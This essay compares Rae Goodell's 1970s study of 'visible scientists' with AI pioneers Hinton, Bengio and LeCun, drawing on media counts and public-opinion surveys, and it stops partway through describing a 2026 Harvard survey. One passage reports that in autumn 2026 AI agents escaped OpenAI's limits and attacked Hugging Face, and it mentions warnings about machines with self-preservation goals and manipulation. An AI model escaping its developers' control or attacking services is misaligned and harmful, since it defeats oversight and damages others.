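# Rae Goodell's "visible scientists" and the AI pioneers who warn of risk

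## What Rae Goodell studied and what she found

A visible scientist is a researcher whom the general public knows by name. In the term's original sense, this fame comes mainly from taking part in political controversy, and much less from discoveries or popular writing. Rae Goodell, an American communication researcher, introduced the idea in her 1975 doctoral dissertation at Stanford University and then in a book, *The Visible Scientists* (1977). She studied scientists such as the chemist Linus Pauling, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who took their arguments about weapons, society and population directly to newspapers and television. She wanted to know how they had become well known, and how their fame affected public debate and their standing among colleagues.

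The question has had new cases since 2023, when several founders of deep learning became prominent voices on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Deep learning is the training of many-layered neural networks on data, and it underlies today's leading AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best known of these founders. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are badly overblown. All three were established scientists long before most newspaper readers had heard of them, and they are now arguing about policy as much as about neural networks. Goodell described people in much the same position half a century ago.

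### The panel of 1972

*Standing in the limelight* (*Physics Today*, 1975) reports that in August 1972 Goodell asked a panel of 24 people, most of them science news writers, which scientists they considered most visible. Their questionnaires gave her 39 names, 13 of them from physics or related fields. She focused on those 39, using 95 personal interviews and more conventional research. The project took about five years.

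| Panel members who named them (of 24) | Scientists |
|---|---|
| 19 | Barry Commoner |
| 14 | Paul Ehrlich |
| 10 | Margaret Mead, Linus Pauling |
| 9 | Edward Teller, Joshua Lederberg |
| 8 | Wernher von Braun, George Wald |
| 7 | Glenn Seaborg |
| 6 | James Watson, Paul Dudley White, Isaac Asimov, Michael DeBakey, René Dubos, B. F. Skinner |
| 5 | William Shockley, Ralph Lapp |
| 4 | Carl Sagan |
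| 3 | Sixteen people, among them Noam Chomsky, Jonas Salk and Benjamin Spock |
| 2 | Five people, among them Edwin Land and Louis Leakey |

Only Commoner, a biologist who campaigned against pollution, and Ehrlich, who warned of overpopulation, came to mind for more than half the panel. Fame was steeply concentrated even among the 39 people on the list. The top four drew 53 of the 202 mentions, over a quarter, while 21 people drew only two or three each. The lower half of the list is uncertain, because the panel was so small that one or two different journalists could have put other names there. The panel recorded who science writers noticed, which is a fair guide to who was in the news but a poorer one to who the public had heard of.

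For the book Goodell narrowed the field to seven main subjects. Nichols (1977), in *The public perception of science*, a review written for *Physics Today*, lists them as Commoner, Ehrlich, Pauling, Mead, the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the planetary scientist Carl Sagan and the physicist William Shockley, and mentions that she surveyed students as well as journalists. These are not the top seven of the tally. Sagan had only four mentions in 1972, eight years before his television series *Cosmos*, while Teller, Lederberg, von Braun, Wald and Seaborg all outscored him, Shockley and Skinner and still did not become main subjects. Nichols describes Seaborg and Dubos as generally less argumentative than the seven. If Goodell chose partly for combativeness, it is no great surprise that combativeness turned up among the traits her subjects shared. (Teller, who hardly avoided a fight, doesn't fit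 that explanation.)

Goodell's dissertation briefly brought her public attention too. *The New York Times* and several magazines wrote about it, and *Time* introduced her as a postdoctoral fellow at MIT. She called the attention "a case of the biter getting bitten". Little, Brown published the book in June 1977. She later took the name A. Rae Simpson, and her MIT profile shows that she worked largely on parenting and the development of teenagers and young adults, leaving others to test her idea.

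### Definition and traits

In her dissertation, Goodell placed her subjects in "the messy world of politics and controversy"; her book calls that world "tumultuous". The book's definition, quoted in *The types of visible scientists* (Olesk, 2021), excludes people who are visible primarily for their discoveries, for popularizing or for leading the scientific community. Later writers have mostly used the term more loosely. In *The Visible Scientist*, a talk by a journalism professor and former science journalist, Dunwoody (2014) applies it to anyone who deftly popularizes both science and the policy issues around it. A Nobel laureate who explains black holes on television and avoids politics may count as a visible scientist in today's usage but not in Goodell's. This difference matters when later studies claim to confirm her findings, because they have usually sampled the wider group.

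Goodell found five traits in the scientists who held the press's attention: they were relevant, controversial, articulate, colorful and reputable as scientists. Relevant scientists worked on hot topics, tied to something the public already worried about. Reporters on deadline need sources who are controversial, colorful and articulate. Scientific reputation is different because reporters cannot confer it. Most of the visible scientists had established themselves firmly among their peers before they entered public life.

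Scientists did not need all five traits to become visible. Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and then used his fame to promote claims about race and intelligence, was not articulate, but Kirkus Reviews called him a canny manipulator and a master of the press conference that gets on the Associated Press wire. The traits were not simply innate, either. Goodell credited her subjects with "sophistication" in dealing with the press, and Declan Fahy, a scholar of scientific celebrity whom Olesk cites, takes her to mean that they partly shaped their public image to fit what the media would select.

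In Goodell's account, visible scientists mostly spoke about policy issues related to science rather than science itself, and they spoke "from personal conscience, not group consensus". Their topics were often well outside the field in which they had earned their reputation. That reputation still got them a hearing, but outside their field it was much weaker evidence that they were right. Shockley is the clearest example. Goodell explained why people listened to scientists such as Commoner, but she did not sort the sound claims from the unsound ones, and Nichols complained that the book veers away from judging the merits of its subjects' views.

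### From inside to outside

Goodell explained the rise of these scientists in loosely Darwinian terms, as the survival of a certain kind of researcher under pressure from the public, the press, the government and science itself. Her account starts after the war, when the need for government money drew scientists out of the laboratory, as did the moral responsibility many felt for the atomic bomb. Through the 1950s they mainly advised officials behind the scenes, which she called inside activity. By the late 1960s many saw the advisory system as secretive and, worse, ineffective. Some turned to outside activity, which meant lobbying, campaigning for candidates, going to court and talking to reporters.

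Science was meanwhile losing some of its public standing, and disenchantment with technology had begun to cost researchers money. Wolfgang Panofsky, who headed the Stanford accelerator laboratory, told Goodell in 1971 that science was caught between people who wanted a better economic return from research and people who wanted more social relevance. Nearly all the founders and members of the Federation of American Scientists in 1946 were physicists, but by 1975 physicists made up only a quarter. Goodell thought the public now wanted "pollution solutions, not particle physics", which helps to explain why two biologists head the tally.

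The last part of the explanation is the press. Reporters wanted exciting stories from accurate, articulate scientists, but most scientists would not provide them. *The Ambivalence of Visible Scientists*, by the sociologist Simone Rödder (2012), quotes Goodell's book on the resulting loop, in which tension between scientists and journalists reduces contact, less contact makes science news worse, and worse news raises the tension. A researcher willing to return reporters' calls therefore stood out. This would hold whether or not the advisory system was failing, and Goodell's evidence does not separate the two causes. Her subjects may have gone public because the advisory system had failed them, or because television had made going public so much more effective.

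### Costs and remedies

Goodell concluded from her interviews that scientists lose their peers' respect if they seek media prominence, or even accept it willingly. Colleagues resented the visible scientists and accused them of abandoning the laboratory, talking about things outside their expertise, and taking claims to the public before referees had checked them. The last objection had institutional backing, since the journal *Physical Review Letters* had announced in 1960 that it would reject any paper whose central results newspapers had already reported.

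Dunwoody recalled similar disapproval from her reporting in those decades. A virus researcher gave her an interview about avoiding flu, which amounted to advice to wash one's hands, then forbade her to print his name because his colleagues would be upset. A specialist society rejected an ear researcher because of a single newspaper story, which it considered unethical advertising, and invited him to apply again in a year if he did better. These are anecdotes told long afterwards, but they concern people with hardly any public profile, so the disapproval extended well beyond Goodell's 39.

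Goodell reported in her dissertation that criticism spurred some of its targets to write and speak more and to explain their views better. She also thought that scientists would do well to put off media work until late in their careers, when they no longer needed their peers' approval. This is shrewd advice for an individual scientist, but if most scientists followed it, public debate would be left to those who are old and eminent.

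Goodell thought that when a small fraction of scientists dominates the news, the public gets a distorted view of the issues because it doesn't hear from the rest. Nichols saw the same problem in Washington, where congressional committees staged hearings with visible scientists whose expertise was "often extended too far". Goodell nevertheless concluded that outspoken scientists were mostly good for science and for the public, since they opened up a closed elite.

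As a remedy, Goodell proposed that more scientists speak in public, and that each make clear whether they were speaking as a scientific authority or as a concerned citizen. The labelling rule is the more useful proposal. It is easy for the speaker to follow and helps the listener judge how much the speaker's credentials count on the point at hand, although it depends on reporters keeping the label when they cut the quotation. The call for more voices is harder to reconcile with her own account of the press, because if reporters select for colour and controversy, most of the new volunteers will stay invisible. Rödder later interviewed genome researchers who had tried, with modest success, to pass journalists on to better-informed colleagues. The journalists kept coming back for the same person, a habit one of them called "rent a mouth".

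### Later tests

Sagan became the test case for how fame could affect a scientist. *Cosmos* reached half a billion viewers in 1980. Fahy (2015), in *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the 'Celebrity Scientist'*, describes how reporters wrote about Sagan's turtlenecks and orange Porsche, and how he faced the wall in restaurants to avoid autograph hunters. Goodell had used "visible" and "celebrity" more or less interchangeably, but scholars since have reserved "celebrity scientist" for someone like the later Sagan, whose personality and private life have become part of popular culture. The National Academy of Sciences refused him membership, and the belief that public fame is a sign of weak research is now called the "Sagan Effect". That belief was wrong about Sagan, who published about 500 papers, roughly one a month over his career.

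Rödder asked why the suspicion persists. She interviewed 55 researchers from the human genome projects in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, from doctoral students to Nobel laureates, some with a media profile and some without. By then universities and funders were urging scientists to communicate. Her interviewees agreed that science as an institution should be visible to the public, but they were uneasy about almost any individual scientist who was. One said that people "a little too comfortable with the camera and the microphone" get looked down on.

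The interviewees tended to attribute this to shyness or jealousy. Rödder argues that the cause is how science grants recognition. Scientific reputation comes from peers, who can judge whether a result is sound, whereas media fame comes from reporters and audiences, who cannot, and who reward news value and performance. Colleagues did not grant a famous scientist this fame and cannot take it away, so they guard more closely the reputation they do control. Some of her interviewees believed that the Academy had held Sagan's papers to a higher standard because he was on television. A postdoctoral researcher who called himself "media shy" meant that someone of his rank should not be in the news, and that he would be willing to appear once he led a group.

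Colleagues did forgive visibility under certain conditions. Everyone in Rödder's sample, visible or not, insisted on sound scientific work. Many also found it easier to accept publicity that came with a post, such as the directorship of an institute, or that a journalist had initiated. Goodell's subjects only partly met these standards, because they had done sound work but sought out the press and spoke for themselves. Rödder's evidence covers what scientists think of famous colleagues much more than what happens to those colleagues' careers.

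In 2023 an international team of science communication researchers published a study of 16 scientists, each the most visible in one country during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020. They included Anthony Fauci in the United States and the virologist Christian Drosten in Germany. The team compiled twelve traits of visible scientists from the work of Goodell and later writers, including seniority, scientific reputation, media skill, involvement in controversy and a willingness to comment outside one's field. All 16 scientists matched at least eight of these traits, fully or in part. Their average age was 59, thirteen were men, and all but three had been involved in public controversy.

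They departed from Goodell's picture in two respects. Most kept to their own area of expertise, and when the Australian immunologist Peter Doherty stepped outside his, he made a point of saying so, consistent with Goodell's labelling rule. Many were also government advisers or officials before they were famous. Fauci worked inside government and in public at the same time, which does not obviously fit her history of scientists leaving the advisory system. A strong scientific reputation may also be a less constant trait than in Goodell's picture. *They never appear on TV*, a survey of German and South African publics by Rödder, Guenther and Joubert (2025), cites research on the Italian media in which visibility during the pandemic was associated with low scientific standing.

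The 16 cases are doubtful confirmation of Goodell's findings. The Covid-19 team picked people for being visible and then checked them against a list that included high media visibility, and it acknowledged that this partly built the result into the method. Goodell's design has the same weakness. She interviewed some people outside her list, such as Panofsky, but neither she nor the Covid-19 team had a matched group of equally eminent scientists who stayed out of the news. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether colour and fluency made these people famous or are just as common among scientists who did not become famous. Neither project measured influence, either. Commoner was the first name science writers thought of in 1972, but a count of mentions can't show how many minds he changed about pollution, or how many laws.

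## How Hinton and Bengio compare with Goodell's description

No published study seems to have applied Goodell's description to Hinton or Bengio, so a comparison has to rely on their public interviews, articles, open letters and testimony. These show fairly well how the two men deal with reporters and officials, but they are a poor guide to what colleagues think of them in private, which Goodell learned from her own interviews.

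### From neural networks to public warnings

Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist at the University of Toronto, worked on neural networks for decades when few others thought them promising. In 1986 he and two colleagues popularized backpropagation, a procedure that traces a network's errors back through its layers and adjusts each connection to reduce them. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition network so much better than its rivals that much of the field switched to deep learning. Google bought their company for $44 million in 2013, according to Fortune (2023), and Hinton worked there for the next decade.

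Bengio, at the University of Montreal, did much of his best-known work on language. In 2003 his group trained a network to predict the next word in a text by representing words as lists of numbers. In 2014 the group introduced attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Today's chatbots rely on both ideas. Bengio never took a job at a large technology company, and he told TIME, "I want to be free in what I do."

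Bengio joined the public campaign before Hinton. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that Bengio had voiced concern for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. Hinton did not sign. He told *The New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticize any company in public until he had left Google. The newspaper broke the news of his departure on 1 May. Two days later, aged 75, he spoke by video to a conference at MIT. He said that systems that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would know how to manipulate people, and that he was not sure there was a solution.

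On 30 May 2023 Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too. A year later *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science* with Bengio and Hinton as the first two of its 25 authors, called for more safety research and for governments able to enforce limits on AI companies. In October 2025 both men signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. The company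 heads who had signed the 2023 statement did not sign this one.

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks. Two days after the announcement, Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man of alarm*, gave equal weight to his two public roles. Goodell's definition leaves out people who are famous mainly for their discoveries, and since the prize Hinton has been famous for both his discoveries and his warnings. He still belongs in her category because his warnings made him widely known before the prize did. Bengio's case is simpler because his prizes never drew much attention outside computing.

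Both men spoke up more often in autumn 2026, after AI agents had escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 16 September Hinton addressed a briefing for US senators led by Bernie Sanders, then talked to the journalists outside. A week later he gave a radio interview (KUAR, 2026, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*). On 13 October *The Guardian* ran an interview with him, and he, Bengio and about 400 other scientists signed an open letter (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). They asked for a new international organisation to set rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to log escapes. This request is much narrower than the 2025 call for a ban, and it is easier to imagine a government granting it.

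By November Hinton was gloomier. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* (2026) reported his view that governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident. Later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in Channel 4 News's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not making nearly enough effort.

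### The five traits

Their relevance came mostly from timing. Deep learning had mattered to specialists for a decade, but it became a public worry only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hinton left Google less than six months later. Bengio has since deliberately tied his argument to the news. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, an article of 9 September, Bengio (2026) presented recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI.

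Both are controversial, though Hinton is much more willing to fight with named people. In March 2025 he called for the Royal Society to expel Elon Musk, and Musk called him "carelessly ignorant", as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a *New York Times* podcast that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Bengio's positions are at least as radical, but he criticises what the companies do, and this gets less press coverage. In October 2026 he publicly urged people who care about safety to quit the leading AI companies, but added that he was not passing judgement on those who stayed.

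Hinton has a gift for short, concrete images. When Huang said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science", Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The line is memorable and explains why a risk of that size would matter, but it doesn't address Huang's complaint about where the figure comes from. Bengio is articulate at greater length, and his most quotable phrases tend to be technical. One example is "preservation goals", which refers to machines having the goal of keeping themselves running. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, used the phrase for a headline in October 2025.

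Bengio fits Goodell's description least well on colour. Hinton told *The Guardian* in October 2026 that "we're creating alien beings" and called the US president a felon in the same interview. Bengio's tone is earnest, and he shows what little colour he has when he is candid about himself, as when he wrote that month about his fears for his children and grandchildren. He still became highly visible, which makes him a second exception, along with Shockley, who became visible without being articulate.

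Neither man's scientific reputation is in doubt, and reporters rely on it heavily. In November 2026, CBS News opened *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* by introducing Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. Kennedy defended Hinton against the label "doomer" solely by pointing to his career, asking her readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who had devoted his life to understanding how AI works.

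### Eminence first

Like most of Goodell's subjects, both men were eminent scientists before the public knew them. Hinton had been a Fellow of the Royal Society for 25 years when he left Google, and he and Bengio already had the Turing Award. Knowingly or not, Hinton also followed Goodell's recommendation to put off media work until his peers' approval could do little more for his career. Bengio was 59 in 2023 and still directing a large AI institute, so he had more of his career left to risk.

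Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, told O'Brien that she objected to such late timing. In 2020 Google had ousted Timnit Gebru, an early researcher on the harms of large language models, and it later forced out Mitchell too. Hinton held a position of power at the company at the time and did not speak out. Mitchell was upset that he now passed over discrimination and abuse that were already happening "to worry about something farther off". Her objection exposes a weakness in Goodell's advice to wait, which protects the scientist who waits but leaves less eminent colleagues who speak sooner without that scientist's support.

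Hinton also faced a restraint that hardly figures in Goodell's account, an employer with billions of dollars at stake in the technology. Goodell's scientists worried about the disapproval of other scientists, and Nichols noted in 1977 that none of them worked in industry. When Hinton left Google, he said that the company had behaved responsibly and that he simply wanted to speak freely. He moved from inside to outside by leaving a company, whereas Goodell's scientists had given up on a government advisory system.

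Bengio asks employees of the leading AI companies to leave too. He grants that they have far more information and resources than the public, and so more ways to change things from within, but he thinks safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race. Scientists who lost faith in Washington's advisory committees in the 1960s reasoned in much the same way.

Both men are good at using the press, as Goodell would have expected. Hinton repeats lines that work. He used "alien beings" with one outlet in October and another in November. The *Guardian* interview and the containment letter appeared on the same day, which may have been luck but gave reporters a proposal to include with the warning. Bengio often writes his own articles, which helps keep editors from cutting his caveats, and he chooses outlets to suit his readers. He made his case in TIME for the general public and a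 month later in *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI, for the people who build it.

It is harder to tell whether Hinton and Bengio have lost their colleagues' respect by becoming visible. Some colleagues were critical from the start. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the "T" in ChatGPT), complained to O'Brien in 2023 of fearmongering that was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. Gomez was not a natural opponent, since Hinton had invested in his company, Cohere. But he objected that the fears were far-fetched and got in the way of practical policy, while Goodell's interviewees had objected to colleagues seeking attention at all. Hinton won his Nobel Prize 17 months after he began his warnings, whereas Sagan never got into the National Academy. The prize is weak evidence that Hinton kept his colleagues' respect, however, because it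 was for work from the 1980s and physicists awarded it.

### Conscience and consensus

In most interviews Hinton speaks from personal conscience, as Goodell's subjects did. He does not represent an organisation, and since 2023 he has had no employer whose reputation his remarks could harm.

Bengio is harder to classify. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, briefs bodies such as the UN Security Council and runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI. As chair, he has to accommodate many experts who disagree, so he cannot put all his own opinions in the report. He is free to do so in his articles, where he writes in the first person ("I reject these arguments", he says of the companies' reasons for racing). He therefore moves between speaking from conscience and speaking for a group, sometimes within a month. He also needs governments to cooperate, which may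 help explain why he insults fewer politicians than Hinton does.

Temperament probably matters as well. Bengio told O'Brien in 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" and he was more of an optimist. He worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help. In a letter in October 2026, he described an effort that might be pushing humanity to the brink, but also wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI under human control.

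The joint statements are better described as acts of personal conscience by a group than as evidence that either man speaks for his field, and Goodell's contrast between conscience and consensus doesn't quite cover them. People sign an open letter because they already agree with it, so 400 signatures show that others share Hinton and Bengio's view, but not how many researchers declined to sign.

### Hinton on Trump

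Goodell wanted scientists to say whether they were speaking as authorities or as citizens. *Standing in the limelight* warned of "sticky ethical questions" when scientists use their professional reputation to promote unrelated personal views. Hinton's *Guardian* interview of October 2026 mixed several kinds of claim, which makes it a good test of this rule. He called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said that Trump's use of "superintelligence" showed the president understood "almost nothing" about AI. International Business Times UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) reports that he also warned against leaving companies to regulate themselves.

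Few people are better qualified than Hinton to judge whether someone understands AI. He is only partly qualified to judge regulation, since he knows what the systems can do but has no special knowledge of which rules would work. He has no special expertise on the president's character or mental health. "Senile" is the most awkward of the three words, because it sounds like a diagnosis and a reader might think a cognitive psychologist is qualified to make one. In the remarks as quoted, Hinton doesn't distinguish his expert judgments from his opinions as a citizen.

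Some of the headlines made the problem worse. *Nobel scientist calls Trump 'senile felon' and spots a troubling flaw* (Yemi, 2026) introduced the insult with Hinton's prize, and Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) introduced it with his nickname. International Business Times UK led with his remark about AI, where his credentials do count. Hinton would at least have done his part if he had said that he was speaking only as a citizen, though the first two headlines would probably have been no different.

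He has criticized Trump before on matters closer to his work. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a June 2026 interview for *Scientific American* (Callaway, 2026), he said that Trump was undermining American science by attacking universities and keeping out foreign graduate students, who he thinks are the usual source of revolutionary ideas. He has supervised such students for decades, so he can say this with some authority. According to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*, he called Trump's attempt to prevent AI regulation "crazy" on CNN and blamed the technology lobby.

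Hinton's attack on Musk in 2025 fits Goodell's description even more closely. He said he wanted Musk expelled from the Royal Society for damaging American scientific institutions, and expressly not for peddling conspiracy theories. Hinton, himself a Fellow, was arguing about who should be a Fellow. His insults to Trump, whom he has called senile, have no such connection to his expertise. They may also make it harder to build alliances with people like Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence alongside Hinton and Bengio.

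### Warning about one's own work

None of Goodell's seven main subjects was famous for warning against a technology of their own making. Commoner, for example, did not help produce the pollution he attacked. The nearest parallel in her account is the responsibility that many scientists felt for the atomic bomb, and Bengio draws on that history too. In his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he cites the American offer of 1946 to place the bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because, he says, neither side would leave the race first.

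He addressed the letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, and its force comes mostly from what he admits about himself. For a long time, he writes, he played down colleagues' safety concerns because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he says. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out, he saw that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and he could no longer avoid connecting his work with the harm it might do. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to earlier warnings.

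Hinton explained his change of mind differently. In May 2023 he said he had recently revised his view of how well these systems could reason. By his account, new evidence persuaded him, whereas Bengio says he had been avoiding evidence that was already there. Bengio's account is easier to believe because it is more damaging to him, but he wrote it almost four years after the event, in a letter meant to persuade people in the position he used to be in. He was also recruiting, since he ends the letter by saying that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

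Bengio's confession also limits how much his reputation can count as evidence about the danger. He was already among the most respected researchers in his field when he thought the danger was remote, so a journalist who relied on his reputation in 2020 would have been reassured.

### Yann LeCun

CBS News counts LeCun as the third of the "godfathers", and he is articulate and colorful. In June 2023 he called fears that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that they were "complete B.S." He argues that language models are less intelligent than a cat in important respects, because they lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and any real grasp of the physical world. He spent about twelve years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company that would build AI with a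 better model of how the world works. His argument against the warnings therefore also supports his business, much as Bengio's argument for them supports LawZero.

Reporters covering a dispute need someone eminent on each side. CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), which aired that September, featured Hinton and also had Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, discuss whether to take talk of threats to humanity seriously. LeCun has filled the role opposite Hinton since 2023. He fits Goodell's five traits as well as Hinton does, and he is more colorful than Bengio. Her description explains why reporters call all three men, but it doesn't help viewers decide whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

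## What news counts, surveys and the policy record show about influence

Reporters can quote a scientist every week without most people learning the scientist's name, and a famous scientist may not change anyone's mind. Goodell's 1972 tally measured only news coverage. There is now a fair amount of evidence about which AI researchers appear in the news, much less about which ones the public can name, and very little about whether Hinton's and Bengio's warnings have changed opinions or laws.

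### News coverage

The fullest count of AI academics in the news is *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 study from the Reuters Institute at Oxford. It searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited AI academics in each country. Ten people received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions.

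Citations, the usual measure of standing among peers, did not predict mentions. But everyone in the sample was among the most cited in their country, so this doesn't show that reporters ignore scientific reputation. They may require it and then choose among eminent sources on other grounds. One British journalist said that broadcasters who find somebody with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with them for too long. Others admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so a single interview can produce many mentions.

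The best predictor of mentions was a tie to industry, which is not one of Goodell's five traits. Only 16% of the academics had such a tie, but they received 64.8% of the mentions. It is unclear whether the tie or the prominence came first, because companies have large press offices that promote their researchers but also hire academics who are already prominent.

Hinton and Bengio both worked in Canada, so that sample presumably left them out. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) analysed Canadian newspaper coverage of AI from 2012 to 2021. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. Hinton was another of the few experts reporters relied on heavily. According to the researchers, both men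 used their interviews to advocate developing and deploying AI. The most cited critic of AI was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions.

Bengio was already a prominent source in Canada before his warnings, but as an expert and promoter. He was not yet a party to a political controversy, which Goodell's definition requires. Anyone who started counting in spring 2023 would credit the warnings with attention he already had. The earlier counts also help explain why the press picked up the warnings so quickly. Reporters did not have to find and vet new critics, because two of their regular sources had changed their message.

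Later studies counted speakers by type. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues examined articles on text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often, but the articles offered practical knowledge of building AI products much more often than independent explanations of how the systems work. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found a stronger tilt towards industry in *The New York Times*. In a sample of its AI articles from January to March 2024, 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, and the newspaper tended to cast experts from outside the industry as sceptics.

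If a company job brings coverage, Hinton should have lost some when he left Google. His many interviews since suggest that he didn't. It would be simple to count how often reporters quoted him or Bengio before and after the spring of 2023, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Public recognition

In February 2023 Rödder and colleagues asked 1,000 Germans and 1,000 South Africans to name up to three living scientists in their own country who regularly appeared in the media. More than half in each country (553 and 545) named nobody. Others named Albert Einstein or Marie Curie, and 82 Germans named the health minister. Only 380 Germans and 321 South Africans named at least one living scientist who worked in their country.

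The virologist Christian Drosten came first in Germany with 174 mentions, about one respondent in six, and the next name had 47. Drosten had explained the Covid-19 pandemic in a regular podcast. Since about five in six respondents did not name him, it would be surprising if most people anywhere could name Bengio. However, recalling a name unprompted is hard, and many more respondents would probably have recognised Drosten from a list or a photograph.

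Wouter Basson led in South Africa with 73 mentions. He is a cardiologist who ran the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological warfare project, and the press called him "Dr. Death". His case, like Shockley's, shows that being well known does not necessarily help a scientist's arguments.

Respondents also rated statements about visible scientists from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), first as descriptions of what these scientists are like and then of what they should be like.

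| Visible scientists... | Germany: are | Germany: should be | South Africa: are | South Africa: should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a good scientific reputation | 3.49 | 4.01 | 4.05 | 4.56 |
| are highly articulate | 3.52 | 4.14 | 4.05 | 4.38 |
| are controversial | 3.09 | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.06 |
| comment outside their expertise | 2.86 | 2.56 | 3.07 | 3.12 |
| share details of their private lives | 2.13 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.11 |

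Germans and South Africans both care a great deal about scientists' reputations and are roughly neutral about controversy. Germans mildly object to scientists commenting outside their expertise, while South Africans, on average, lean slightly towards accepting it. People who thought visible scientists had good reputations tended to trust scientists in general (a correlation of 0.50 in Germany and 0.46 in South Africa). Whether people thought visible scientists strayed outside their field had almost no relation to trust. Hinton's remarks about Trump may therefore hurt his public standing less than Goodell's labelling rule implies, although these are correlations and concern trust in scientists as a group.

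In their own words, many respondents worried more about scientists getting too close to politicians. One thought a panel would be more trustworthy than an individual, because "you can fool the average person, but you cannot fool your peers". Bengio chairs panels that governments set up, so working with peers could make people trust him more, but his ties to government could also worry them.

The survey can't show how well known the AI pioneers are. Rödder and colleagues finished their fieldwork two months before Hinton left Google, and they accepted only scientists in the respondent's own country, which ruled out Hinton and Bengio. They also found that the names people gave closely followed the news, and concluded that visibility is temporary for most scientists. Hinton or Bengio might well come first in a Canadian version in autumn 2026, but the number of people who left the answer blank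 would also be worth checking.

### Public opinion

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites two polls that used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023 YouGov put the statement to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% did. These figures show that the signatories' view had a good deal of support, at least among voters. They can't show that the signatories created that support, because nobody could have polled on the statement before it existed and so there is no earlier figure to compare.

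*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that there is little strong evidence that prominent news coverage of authority figures warning about AI has increased public interest in regulation, and that people react badly to hearing about existential risk. Interest in regulation is a demanding test of influence, though, because someone may come to believe that AI is dangerous and still do nothing about it, especially if no law is up for debate.

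Greg Kestin and Nate Soares tried to observe opinions changing at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

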